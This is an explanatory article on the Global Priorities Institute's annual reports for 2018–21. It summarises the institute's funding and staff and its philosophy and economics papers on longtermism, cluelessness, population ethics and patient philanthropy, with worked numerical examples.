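# The Global Priorities Institute's annual reports, 2019 to 2021

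## The institute and its first annual report, 2018–19

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources. It opened in January 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. The philosopher Hilary Greaves directed it until the economist Eva Vivalt took over in 2023. Greaves wrote the institute's first research agenda in December 2017 with William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others.

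The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) called its subject global priorities research, meaning academic work on what someone should do with a given amount of resources if the aim is to do the most good. In a page looking back on its seven years, GPI explains that it meant "good" impartially, without special weight for one's own country or generation. Philosophers in the field ask how to compare outcomes and how to act when unsure, while economists work on growth, catastrophic risk and how far to discount future benefits. GPI formally belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but in 2020 its staff worked in the same building as the Department of Economics, according to its job advertisement *Predoctoral Research Fellow Economics 2020*.

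GPI also wanted academics elsewhere to take up the subject. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) wrote that many ideas from effective altruism had not entered the academic mainstream because they lacked rigorous foundational research. Their "core belief" was that this research had to come before the ideas were widely used to set priorities.

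Most of the money came from a few donors. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended £2,410,953 over five years, according to its grant page, *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*. Two private philanthropists committed another £2 million at the start.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) reported on its work once a year. Greaves wrote the first report, which covers the academic year 2018–19, and GPI posted it on 24 December 2019 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The second report covers 2019–20. The third, *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*, covers 2020–21 and is listed on the Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page with the date 28 January 2022.

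### A small team and a narrow focus

GPI's first full academic year was 2018–19. Two new postdocs joined at the start of the year, and every researcher with a doctorate was a philosopher. Greaves said that this had shaped GPI's output and that the institute was "particularly keen" to hire economists. The first arrived the following year.

The institute's main decision of the year was to concentrate on longtermism, roughly the view that the most cost-effective ways to do good lie in influencing the very far future. Every researcher took on at least one project centrally about it. The new research agenda, published in February 2019, discussed longtermism at length and listed it first, replacing cause prioritisation (choosing which of the world's problems to work on), which had been first of three research areas in the December 2017 agenda. Greaves and colleagues predicted that longtermism would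 stay the main focus for at least two more years, because the ideas seemed plausible, would change a great deal if correct, and were being studied by few people.

The longtermist half of the agenda begins with how to define longtermism and how strong the case for it is, followed by whether the continued existence of humanity is a good thing at all. Later topics include catastrophic risk, intergenerational governance, and economic indices suited to longtermism. The other half covers general problems of setting priorities, such as discounting, hedging and coordination among altruists. An appendix lists animal welfare among the topics that GPI did not intend to work on in the near future.

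The agenda has no separate heading for artificial intelligence. One reader, replying to the Global Priorities Institute's *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* (2019), noticed that it also left out the broader question of which risks to the future are the most worrying. The reader guessed that GPI was leaving that question to others, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. GPI answered other comments on the post but not that one.

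By the time of the annual report, GPI had put 13 working papers on its website, most of them about longtermism. (A working paper is one that an institute posts itself, before or without journal publication.) GPI had also held two Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research and a workshop on the economics of catastrophe. The entry bar at these two-day meetings was deliberately low, so a participant could give a three-minute outline of a half-formed idea. In the summer, 14 junior researchers came for up to about eight weeks under the Early Career Conference Programme (ECCP). Each worked on a project with a GPI researcher and presented it at a closing conference. Ten senior academics also visited.

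Funding to date was £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors. Greaves listed three near-term ambitions: a larger research team, especially in economics; a broader and deeper network of outside researchers, with good visits for junior people thinking of moving into the field; and more of GPI's own research, still mostly on longtermism.

An appendix to the report summarises five of the working papers, none of which is about AI. Three form a dispute about whether longtermism is true and what would follow from it, and the other two bear on particular steps in it.

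### The argument for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a draft from September 2019, Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger view than the rough one above. They argue that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is among the few whose expected effects on the very long-run future are best. "Very long-run" means everything after some distant date, perhaps 100 or even 1,000 years from now, and effects before that date would do little more than break ties. This view is axiological strong longtermism (axiology is the theory of what makes outcomes better or worse). The deontic version is the same claim about the option one *ought* to choose.

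Their test case is Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 who will fund whichever project would improve the world the most.

The argument starts from the number of people who could live in the future. Suppose there is a 1% chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, with ten billion people in each century. The expected number of future people is then a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>), about 100,000 times the number alive today. Greaves and MacAskill consider this estimate cautious because it leaves out space settlement.

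Greaves and MacAskill next assume that all consequences matter equally, whenever they occur. This rules out a "rate of pure time preference", a discount on well-being merely because it comes later. Even a small discount would defeat the argument. At 1% a year, well-being from year 100 onwards makes up no more than about 37% of the total, however long the future lasts. (The draft mistakenly puts it at about a third of the *first century's* share; the correct figure is about 58%, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Greaves and MacAskill say they know of no moral philosophers who would defend such a discount. Their GPI colleague Andreas Mogensen came closer than most in "The only ethical argument for positive δ"? (*Philosophical Studies*, 2022), where he argues that partiality towards nearer generations, like partiality towards kin, can support a discount when the global community decides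 as a whole.

With both assumptions in place the comparison is simple. Let $\Delta S$ be the average yearly difference in value between two options during the short run of $t$ years, and $\Delta L$ the average yearly difference from then until the end of the future at $T$. The total difference is

$$t\,\Delta S + (T-t)\,\Delta L.$$

If the short run is a century, a 1% chance that the long run lasts a billion years gives it an expected length of ten million years, 100,000 times that of the short run. So the long-run effect per year can be 100,000 times smaller than the short-run effect per year and still match it in expected total.

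The effects of anything Shivani does might fade so quickly that the near-term effects outweigh the long-term ones. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and regard it as the most serious objection to their view. They reply that some effects do not fade, because the world has "attractor states", which tend to last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. If the world may soon settle into one of several such states, and Shivani can shift the odds towards a better one, her influence lasts as long as that state does.

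Human extinction is the clearest example. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2007 calculation by Jason Matheny that $20 billion of asteroid defence would save eight billion life-years in expectation, at $2.50 each. But they do not want their argument to depend only on extinction, because it would not be an astronomical loss on some reasonable views. On "person-affecting" views, for example, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing.

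They therefore add cases in which humanity survives but its future goes better or worse. For a world government, suppose that

- there is a 1% chance of one forming within a century;
- $1 billion of good grants would raise average well-being under it by 0.1%;
- there is a 0.1% chance that this improvement lasts until the end of civilisation.

Shivani's $10,000 is then worth 100 lives, if impact is proportional to spending. For AI, they suppose that $1 billion would cut the probability of an existential catastrophe by 0.001%, which makes her $10,000 worth 100,000 lives. Her $10,000 would save about three lives if she gave it to the Against Malaria Foundation, at $3,500 per life.

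These figures are suppositions, and Greaves and MacAskill grant that one could debate them. The world-government case beats malaria nets by a factor of about 35, so anyone who thinks just one of its inputs is 50 times too high gets the opposite answer. The AI case wins by a factor of about 35,000, but it depends on a single guess, with no data behind it, about what a billion dollars can do. Greaves and MacAskill need only one such case to work. They also argue that if Shivani cannot tell which long-term project is best, she can pay for research into the question or save her money until a good opportunity appears. A critic would have to show that no worthwhile project exists now and that there is almost no hope of finding one later.

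Getting from one good long-term project to the general thesis takes a short calculation. Suppose the largest available long-run gain is ten times the largest short-run gain, and no option does serious short-run harm. An option that gives up more than a tenth of the long-run gain cannot make up the loss in the short run, so the best option overall must have at least nine-tenths of the best long-run effect. It is therefore among the few options that are best for the far future, as the thesis requires.

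The calculations assume total utilitarianism, on which the better outcome is the one with more total well-being, and they rank options by expected value. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the conclusion does not depend on either assumption. They argue that aversion to risk about how the world goes strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes. Donors who are instead averse to the risk that their own donation achieves nothing will prefer malaria nets, but that seems to Greaves and MacAskill the wrong attitude for an altruist. They find it harder to answer the view that tiny benefits to very many people can never outweigh a large benefit to one. They treat it as a view about duty, which does not affect their axiological thesis, and object that it would also excuse people from voting or cutting their emissions. Karri Heikkinen of University College London disputed their claim that the conclusion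 is compatible with such views in a 2022 paper in the Global Priorities Institute's own series.

The draft covers cluelessness, being unable to tell which option has the better long-run consequences, only in a footnote and briefly in a paragraph on ambiguity. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021), a revision dated June 2021, has a section on it. The paper was published in 2025 in the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*.

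### From what is best to what one ought to do

Shivani wants to do the most good, so she should choose the best option. Most people have other commitments, and most moral views outside consequentialism allow them to favour their own projects and families (prerogatives). These views also hold that some acts, such as lying, are wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome (constraints). Someone could therefore accept that funding work on the far future is best and still deny any duty to do it.

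Greaves and MacAskill bridge this gap with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. They argue that the options best for the very long run are enormously better than those best for the short run. When the stakes are that high, prerogatives and constraints tend to give way, and one ought to do what is best. So one ought to choose the options that are best for the long run. To support the second step, they point to Britain in the Second World War, where people plausibly had a duty to live frugally, leave their families and risk their lives, though they would have no such duty in ordinary times. They add that longtermism usually requires much less, such as changing careers or donating elsewhere.

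In *Staking our future*, Mogensen (2019) rejects the middle step. His argument relies on the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Which people come to exist depends on exactly when their parents conceive them, and almost any action with wide effects changes that timing. A policy that makes life better in 500 years will therefore also bring different people into existence. Those people will have better lives than the others would have had, but the policy will not have made any particular person better off.

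Rhys Southan, in *Summary: Staking our future*, retells the paper's central example. Hiroko will be equally content whatever she decides. If she can have either a mildly happy child or no child, she may have the child. If she can have either a gloriously happy child or no child, she may have none. Now all three options are open to her. Since she may choose no child over the gloriously happy one, and the mildly happy child over none, it is hard to see why she may not have the mildly happy child when she could have had the gloriously happy one. Having the gloriously happy child would be better, but she is not obliged to.

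Mogensen explains this with the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's power to *justify* an act and its power to *require* one. Saving a stranger at great personal risk can justify breaking an important promise, although nobody is required to attempt the rescue. Mogensen thinks making the far future happier might similarly justify neglecting duties to people alive now, but does not oblige anyone to act.

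The argument is weakest where it moves from comparing Hiroko's options in pairs to considering all three together, because adding an option can change what is permissible. A passer-by may refuse to run into a burning building, but it doesn't follow that, once inside, she may carry out one child and leave a second whom she could have carried at no extra risk. Mogensen could reply that the second child is a real person with a complaint, whereas nobody can complain of not having been Hiroko's happier child. The underlying disagreement is over whether an act can be wrong when nobody has a complaint against it.

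Greaves and MacAskill had anticipated this kind of reply. They wrote that climate policy also changes who will be born, so the reply would free governments from any duty to take serious action on climate change, a conclusion they called "clearly wrong". Their argument has force, though part of such a duty could rest on harm to people already alive. Mogensen's objection applies only to raising the average well-being of future people, but Greaves and MacAskill had chosen that route to keep their argument independent of disputed views about extinction. If Mogensen is right, the version of longtermism that is safest as a claim about value gives the least support to a claim about duty. His essay remains a working paper.

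### Whether the effects last

Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher at GPI, tried to quantify the washing-out worry in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The paper uses two simple models to compare two ways of spending $1 million. The first is to fund public health programmes in the developing world, which yields an expected 10,000 extra quality-adjusted life years (each is equal to a year of life in full health). The second is to fund research on preventing pandemics, in the hope of averting an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

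If the research prevents a catastrophe, the benefit lasts only as long as nothing cancels it. Tarsney calls anything that would cancel it an exogenous nullifying event, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper distinguishes two kinds. A negative event brings about the bad state after all, as when humanity survives the pandemic but dies out from another cause 5,000 years later. A positive event would have brought about the good state anyway, as when a new intelligent species would have evolved after human extinction and built a civilisation of equal worth. In both cases, the grant makes no difference from that point on.

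The calculation multiplies the value of civilisation in each future year by the probability that no nullifying event has yet occurred, and adds up the results. Write $p$ for the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that the $1 million buys, $v(t)$ for the value of civilisation in year $t$, and $r$ for a constant yearly rate of nullifying events. The expected benefit is then

$$p\int_0^{T} v(t)\,e^{-rt}\,dt,$$

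and the research wins if this comes to more than 10,000. The factor $e^{-rt}$ works just like a discount rate, but it comes from uncertainty about whether the effect survives and implies nothing about future people mattering less.

The result depends heavily on $r$, as some illustrative round numbers, not Tarsney's, show. Suppose civilisation is worth a steady ten billion life years annually, the grant cuts the risk by one in ten trillion, and $T$ is very distant. The integral is then about $0.001/r$. The research does more good only if nullifying events are rarer than one in ten million years, which is a demanding condition. But if civilisation spreads through space at a constant speed, its value grows with the cube of time. The integral is then proportional to $1/r^4$, and making nullifying events ten times rarer multiplies the benefit by ten thousand. Even a small probability of such growth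 can account for most of the sum.

In an earlier draft of the paper, Tarsney concluded that the case for longtermism may depend on "plausible but non-obvious empirical claims", or else on "a tolerance for Pascalian fanaticism". Fanaticism means letting a minuscule probability of an astronomical payoff settle the decision, as in Pascal's wager on the existence of God. This conclusion doesn't refute the washing-out hypothesis, but longtermists can answer it if they either defend specific claims about the future or accept a way of making decisions that many people find absurd. The paper was published in the journal *Synthese* in 2023.

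In the last of the five papers, which also deals with fanaticism, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Greaves propose that a person torn between moral theories should treat them as parties to a negotiation. Compared with weighing theories by expected value, this approach seems somewhat less likely to let a very improbable theory dominate because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. The *Journal of Moral Philosophy* published the paper in 2023.

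## The 2019–20 report: the pandemic year and the first economists

GPI's second annual report is harder to find than the other two, which are on the EA Forum. The institute's closing page lists papers and research agendas but no annual reports. The details of the year below come from grant pages, papers and other sources of the time, except for the report's statement of aims, which Nuño Sempere quotes in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), a review of a dozen groups. GPI had used almost the same words a year earlier.

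### Money, staff and the pandemic

GPI spent about £850,000 in 2019–20, up from £600,000 the year before. It had planned to spend £1.4 million and fell short because of the pandemic. It then planned to spend about £1.4 million in 2020–21.

Much of what Greaves had hoped to do for outside researchers depended on travel. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had announced that participants in the next Early Career Conference Programme would come to Oxford. Seminars were easier to move online, and GPI held one every Friday in June 2020, according to its *Global Priorities Seminar* (2020). The Oxford philosopher John Broome gave the first, on whether it makes sense to discount later well-being.

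GPI was not short of money. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3,298,715, which GPI intended to use to hire more early-career research fellows in philosophy or economics. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2020)* gives little reasoning for the amount. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as it had in 2018, and the review committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy later recommended another £2,391,333 over four years, as part of its work to get more people researching humanity's long-run future.

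Open Philanthropy did not usually cover an organisation's whole budget, so GPI planned to raise about £1 million more elsewhere. That figure comes from *Why I've come to think global priorities research is even more important than I thought*, an article in which the careers charity 80,000 Hours recommends GPI to donors and discloses that two of its own trustees worked at GPI.

Greaves had been keen to hire economists, and in its second report the Global Priorities Institute welcomed two, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, along with two philosophers, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. All four were postdocs who had started in autumn 2020, just after the year the report covers.

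The pandemic doesn't seem to have slowed GPI's output of papers. GPI had posted 13 papers in total by its first report, and *Longtermist institutional reform* (John and MacAskill, 2020) is number 14 in its series for 2020 alone. It suggests ways for governments to represent future people, such as impact assessments, citizens' assemblies and a separate legislative chamber. The series includes work by outsiders (Tyler John was at Rutgers University).

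Three of the 2020 papers bear directly on the argument for strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill had added up everyone's well-being and ranked options by expected value, but claimed that their conclusion did not depend on either step. The new papers examine what happens to the argument when someone refuses to add up well-being, rejects expected value, or cannot estimate the long-run effects at all.

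### Why an average can behave like a sum

The average view ranks outcomes by well-being per person, whereas the total view ranks them by the sum. The average view appears to weaken the case for longtermism, because it seems to rank a future with a quadrillion happy people no higher than one with a billion equally happy people.

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, another GPI philosopher, show that this changes once the average includes everyone whose life present choices cannot affect. They call these the background population. Suppose it has $N$ members with average well-being $a$, and someone's choice adds $n$ more with average well-being $w$. The average then rises by

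$$\frac{Na+nw}{N+n}-a=\frac{n(w-a)}{N+n}.$$

If $n$ is tiny compared with $N$, the denominator hardly changes as $n$ grows, so the gain is nearly proportional to the number of people added.

In an invented example, a million beings have well-being of 1 each. Adding 1,000 people at 5 raises the average to 1.0040, and adding 2,000 raises it to 1.0080, so doubling the number of people added almost exactly doubles the gain. This is no longer true when the added group is as large as the background population. A million people at 5 raise the average from 1 to 3, but two million raise it only to about 3.67, so the second million adds a third as much as the first.

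However, the average view converges on a critical-level view rather than the total view. On a critical-level view, a new life counts for the amount by which its well-being exceeds a fixed level, which here is the background average. In the example, adding a person with well-being of 0.5 lowers the average, so the average view counts it as a loss, while the total view counts it as a gain because the life is worth living. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other views that do not simply add up well-being. For instance, various egalitarian theories converge on views that add up well-being but give extra weight to the worse off.

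The practical importance of this depends on the size of the background population. Roughly 100 billion humans have ever lived, far fewer than the quadrillion future people in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, but past animals make the background much larger. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 100 billion mammals were alive at any one time for 100 million years, and that each lived for a year. That makes 10<sup>19</sup> mammals, or 10,000 for every future person. If future people are better off than the average past rodent, someone who holds the average view has nearly as strong a reason to prevent human extinction as someone who adds up well-being above the rodent's level.

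An obvious reply is to leave past animals out of the average. A standard objection to averaging over all of history is that the value of having a child today would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which many people find absurd. But if only present and future people count, the background is too small for the result to hold. If the animals are included and their lives were mostly miserable, with an average of −2, say, then adding people at −1 would raise the average, and creating people who suffer would count as an improvement. I expect some readers to give up the average view at this point, and with it the objection to longtermism that it seemed to provide.

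The journal *Ergo* published the paper in 2024, according to the Global Priorities Institute.

### Long shots without expected value

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* addresses people who distrust expected value because it leads to fanaticism. He starts from stochastic dominance, a principle that such people can accept. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of payoff, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level.

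This principle alone settles very little. In an invented example, a 1% chance of 200 units has twice the expected value of a sure gain of 1 unit. But the sure gain is far more likely to produce at least 1 unit, so neither option dominates.

Now suppose the agent cares about the total value of the world and is very unsure what the rest of it is worth. The sure gain lifts the total over a given threshold only if the rest of the world falls short of it by no more than 1 unit. The gamble has a 1% chance of doing so if the shortfall is anywhere up to 200 units. If all shortfalls in that range are about equally likely, the gamble is twice as likely to make the difference. If the uncertainty is spread widely enough, the same holds for every threshold, and the gamble dominates.

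With a one-in-a-trillion chance of a correspondingly vast prize, the uncertainty would have to be spread nearly evenly over a range trillions of units wide, which is much harder to believe. Sempere concludes that, in practice, sceptics about expected value might accept some long shots if the probability is "small, but not too small". He is "very skeptical" that stochastic dominance can be a complete decision theory.

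### Deciding when the long run is unreadable

*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen 2020) takes up the problem of cluelessness, in which the agent, unlike Tarsney's, doesn't know the odds. Someone who gives to a malaria charity may affect population growth, politics and technology for centuries, and there are reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no clear way to weigh them.

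They see two problems here. The first is decision paralysis, because if the long-run effects matter most and nobody can compare them, there seems to be no basis for choosing anything. The second is that decisions become too demanding, because a responsible person would apparently have to investigate the next thousand years before making even everyday choices.

After rejecting existing solutions to both, Thorstad and Mogensen distinguish substantive rationality, which concerns the option someone chooses, from procedural rationality, which concerns how they choose it. A person can decide sensibly even if they are unable to find out which option is best. They argue that heuristics, meaning simple rules that use only part of the available information, are often rational for clueless people. One well-known heuristic is satisficing, which means setting a standard for each thing that matters and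 taking the first option that meets them all.

The usual defence of heuristics is partly that they give fairly good decisions with little effort, which matters because people have limited powers of calculation. Sometimes a heuristic also gives better decisions than a method that uses more information, because the extra information is mostly noise.

Another example with invented numbers shows when this helps a clueless person. Option A is better than B by 10 units in the short run. The long-run difference is typically about 10 units and could favour either option, but her guess at it is typically off by 100. If she adds her guess to the short-run figure, she picks the better option about 55% of the time. If she ignores the long run, she picks it 84% of the time. (Both percentages assume that the long-run difference and the errors in her guesses are normally distributed around zero.) An ideal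 reasoner would scale the guess down to almost nothing, so ignoring it gives nearly the same result with no effort.

Longtermists, however, think that long-run effects are far larger than short-run ones. If the typical long-run difference and the typical error are both multiplied by 100 and the short-run difference stays at 10, ignoring the long run is little better than tossing a coin. The agent who uses her guess is right about 53% of the time, and that small edge matters a lot when the stakes are so large. So the argument that ignoring the long run gives better decisions works only if long-run effects are modest or the guesses contain no information. Otherwise, the case for ignoring the long run has to rest on the time and effort that thinking about it takes.

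That burden is a poor excuse for a foundation with millions to give away, though it is a good one for someone choosing a birthday present. The paper's subtitle, *How to get away with ignoring what matters most in ordinary decision-making*, fits this limit.

In *Tough Enough?*, also from 2020, the same two philosophers defend robust satisficing for long-term policy. This means looking for a policy that does well enough across a wide range of possible futures instead of the one with the highest expected value. *Synthese* published that paper in 2022, but *Heuristics for clueless agents* was still a working paper when GPI closed.

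### Sempere's doubts about practical effect

Sempere wanted to know how work of this kind could change anything outside philosophy. He called himself uncertain both about its value and about his own ability to judge it, and listed six possible routes:

- Clearer philosophy could improve how donors allocate money. For a funder as large as Open Philanthropy or the Gates Foundation, even a subtle change of view could move large sums.
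- An academic consensus in favour of longtermism could support later changes in policy.
- Academic prestige could bring political influence whether or not the research was useful. Parliament might listen to an Oxford professor on future generations simply because of the professorship.
- New ideas could lead to new organisations. His example was Philip Trammell's work on patient philanthropy, the idea of investing money now to give away much later.
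- Good philosophy could help the movement grow inside universities, for instance through courses on longtermism.
- A very clear understanding of ethics and decision theory could help people build safer AI, though he thought this was not GPI's focus. (Trammell and Anton Korinek did write about AI that year, but their subject was economic growth.)

He thought GPI was mainly aiming for academic consensus, and that hiring economists would help it gain the prestige to influence policy. He was "confused" about the value of the papers themselves, though people he respected had told him some were great. He also thought the economics research was more valuable than the philosophy, but didn't explain why.

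The route through donors looks weaker than he suggests, at least for the papers above. Open Philanthropy already funded work on the long-run future, so a proof that the average view also supports such work would give it little reason to change its funding. Donors who had not funded this work because they held the average view would have more reason to start, but there can't be many of them. The route through new organisations has a clearer success in the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which the charity Founders Pledge launched later in 2021.

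People connected with several of the other organisations answered Sempere in the comments on the EA Forum. GPI does not appear to have replied.

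## The 2020–21 report: new research themes and plans for 2022

GPI had 15 full-time researchers when it posted its third report in January 2022. The report covers late 2020 to late 2021, when nearly all of GPI's events were still online.

The Global Priorities Institute counted seven new working papers for the year, although its appendix lists eight, two of which have 2020 paper numbers. It sent seven papers to leading journals and had two accepted. Outside authors added another eight papers to the series, four in economics and four in philosophy.

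Meeting online made it cheaper to take part. GPI held three-day workshops in December 2020, March 2021 and June 2021, which drew 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside the institute; 23 of the economists and 25 of the philosophers presented research. The Early Career Conference Programme had 26 participants, nearly twice as many as in 2019, though it was shortened to four weeks. Eight senior academics visited remotely. The economist Chad Jones of Stanford gave the annual Atkinson lecture, and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson of Stockholm University gave the Parfit lecture.

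Three more philosophers joined as postdocs: Hayden Wilkinson in August 2021, Adam Bales in October, and Timothy Williamson in January 2022. This Williamson is not the Oxford logic professor of the same name.

Open Philanthropy's grant of £2,391,333 dates from June 2021. Spread over four years, it comes to just under £600,000 a year, well under half of what GPI had planned to spend in 2020–21. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a further £2,005,206 over two years, this time classing the grant as work on global catastrophic risks rather than on the long-run future.

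### A trial of politics and institutions

GPI spent part of the year looking for new subjects. Its largest trial was a year-long pilot project on politics and institutions, which left the group with three questions:

- Do increasing returns and thresholds in political change undermine the rule that neglected causes offer more impact?
- Should impartial altruists want institutions to be more centralised and uniform, or less?
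- How can democracies represent future generations and others who cannot vote?

John and MacAskill had already written about representing future people. The question about neglected causes bears more directly on how effective altruists choose what to fund. They usually look for problems that few people work on, because they expect diminishing returns. If the benefit of spending grows with its logarithm, the good done by an extra pound is proportional to $1/x$, where $x$ is the amount the cause already has. An extra pound then does ten times as much good for a cause with £1 million as for an equally important cause with £10 million.

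Political campaigns often don't work like this. If a law passes only when the campaign for it raises £10 million, a donor with £1 million achieves nothing by giving to a campaign that stalls at £3 million, but gets the law passed by giving to one that already has £9 million. In practice nobody knows where the threshold lies, so the donor has to estimate the chance that the next million will reach it. That chance may be tiny for a very small campaign, highest for a medium-sized one, and tiny again for one with more than enough money. Neglectedness is a good guide only among campaigns larger than the size at which the chance is highest.

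Early money can still matter if other donors later supply the rest, so a donor also has to guess what the others will do. A foundation that could pay the whole £10 million has an easier decision because it can compare the full cost with the full benefit.

Jacob Barrett and Loren Fryxell planned a joint paper on this question. The publications list on the Global Priorities Institute's closing page includes no paper they wrote together, and its political philosophy section has six entries.

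Smaller working groups studied social justice, the value of the future, and option value. Option value is relevant to extinction because later generations can decide whether humanity's continued existence is a good thing only if humanity survives. But values may drift, and people with worse values might choose badly.

Two of the year's papers also deal with extinction. Mogensen wrote about the Asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy life does not make it better. Extinction then seems desirable, because it prevents miserable lives, and preventing happy ones makes the world no worse. Mogensen argued that this misunderstands the sense in which happy lives are neutral. Teruji Thomas tried to counter the Doomsday Argument, which concludes that the world will probably end soon. If that argument were sound, a future of a quadrillion people would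 be much less likely.

### How many decisions longtermism covers

The year's main criticism of longtermism came from inside GPI. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) asked how wide the class of decisions covered by strong longtermism really is. Greaves and MacAskill had argued mainly about a philanthropist who can fund anything, but other longtermists had applied the view more widely. Owen Cotton-Barratt had suggested that people should consider the far future even when choosing what to talk about at dinner.

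Thorstad concentrates on what he calls swamping options. Let $\Delta S$ and $\Delta L$ be the short-term and long-term value that an option adds, compared with doing nothing. An option $o$ is a swamping option if

$$E[\Delta L_o] > \max_{o'} \left|E[\Delta S_{o'}]\right|.$$

In words, its expected long-term benefit is larger than the expected short-term effect, good or bad, of any available option. Longtermism could also be true without swamping, if whatever is best for the near future were usually best for the far future too, as some people think is true of economic growth. But the stakes-sensitivity argument, which infers a duty from a claim about what is best, needs long-term stakes far larger than everything else.

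The rarity thesis is that few of the options people face are swamping options. One argument for it is that most actions are very unlikely to have large and lasting effects. Suppose an option's long-term effect follows a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of a benefit above fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and astronomical benefits add almost nothing to the expected value. Thorstad calls this rapid diminution. He cites research on American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, which found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least damaged areas half a century later.

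Some events do have lasting effects. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but even now it is hard to say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad's other reason is that possible benefits and harms largely cancel out when nobody can predict which will occur. He calls this "washing out", a phrase Greaves and MacAskill use for effects that fade.

He needs both reasons because cancellation makes long-run effects small only where enormous effects are already improbable. An example with invented numbers shows this. Someone starts with no idea whether an action's long-run effect is good or bad, then forecasts a gain of 1,000 lives. If the typical error in such forecasts is ten times the typical size of the effect, and both are normally distributed, the forecaster should shrink the estimate to about a hundredth, or 10 lives. But if effects of a billion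 lives were common, the same correction to a forecast of a billion would still leave ten million.

There is little evidence about the size of forecasting errors. In a talk to GPI colleagues on *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad said he had asked a research assistant to look for reviews of past predictions. The assistant found some reviews, of mixed quality, for forecasts 20 or 30 years ahead, but nothing credible for 100 years or more outside a few scientific fields.

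Thorstad draws two limits from the rarity thesis. The original version of *The scope of longtermism* calls one the area challenge. A donor who has decided to fund deworming and is choosing between two programmes will probably find no swamping option, because each could help or harm the far future in countless ways. The donor should therefore choose between them based on their short-term benefits.

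The other limit comes from option unawareness. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness would, through some chain of events, greatly improve the next thousand years, but no donor knows who they are. If, for illustration, one option in a thousand were a swamping option, a list of ten charities would have about a 1% chance of containing one, while a list of every physically possible donation almost certainly would contain one. The donor could search for a swamping option, but the search might cost more than curing the disease.

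Thorstad thinks longtermism holds for a philanthropist who can give to anything, so he does not call himself a sceptic about it. His example is the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects that Congress funded to track dangerous asteroids. For $70 million, they mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. An asteroid of that size hits the Earth roughly once every 600,000 years. He assumes that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and he uses a low estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> future lives. Counting only impacts in the next century, he gets a cost of $7 per future life, compared with several thousand dollars for the best short-term charities.

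That figure is wrong. His assumptions give

$$10^{13}\times\frac{1}{6000}\times 10^{-6}\approx 1{,}700$$

expected lives, at about $42,000 each. The $7 figure leaves out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. On Thorstad's most cautious assumptions, the survey therefore does worse than malaria nets. With Greaves and MacAskill's quadrillion future people, it costs about $420 per life and beats their $3,500 figure for malaria nets by a factor of eight. So the example still works, but not on "anything but the most conservative" estimate by the huge margin he describes.

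Longtermists can reply that donors can always give to asteroid monitoring, and that the rarity of swamping options doesn't matter if everyone knows of one and can choose it. This is a good reply for unrestricted donors, whose case Thorstad concedes anyway, but it doesn't apply to a health ministry that can spend its budget only on health. It also relies on a field where forecasts are unusually good and surveys have already found most of the largest objects, so another dollar probably buys less than it did in the 1990s.

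In their 2021 revision, Greaves and MacAskill narrowed their claim, defending strong longtermism only for the most important decisions facing humanity today, though Thorstad notes that they remain sympathetic to a wider version.

### Donors who wait

A philanthropist who accepts longtermism still has to decide when to spend. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) examined donors who fund the same cause but discount the future at different rates. Economists almost always model donors to a shared cause as having the same rate, but Trammell found that even slight differences can greatly change the result. In the simplest cases, patient donors invest everything at first and impatient donors have nothing left to spend later.

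In an invented example, a foundation has $80 million and a patient donor has $20 million. Each can spend money now or invest it at 5% a year and spend it in 30 years, when it will have grown 4.3-fold. Both believe that every doubling of total spending at a given time does the same amount of good. The patient donor values good done in 30 years as much as good done now, so she would like half of the combined $100 million invested. The foundation values good done in 30 years only a fifth as much as good done now, so it would like about $17 million invested.

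The patient donor wants more than $20 million set aside for later, so she invests all her money, which grows to about $86 million over thirty years. The foundation wants less than $20 million set aside, so it spends all its money now. If she had instead divided her money as the foundation would, she would have raised current spending from $80 million to about $97 million and left only $14 million for later.

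Trammell shows that the relative gain from acting patiently typically grows without limit as the patient donor's share of the money shrinks. Impatient donors also have a first-mover advantage, because they can spend early and leave the later years to others. Trammell also considers an extreme case in which patient philanthropists invest for centuries, until they own a substantial share of the world's wealth.

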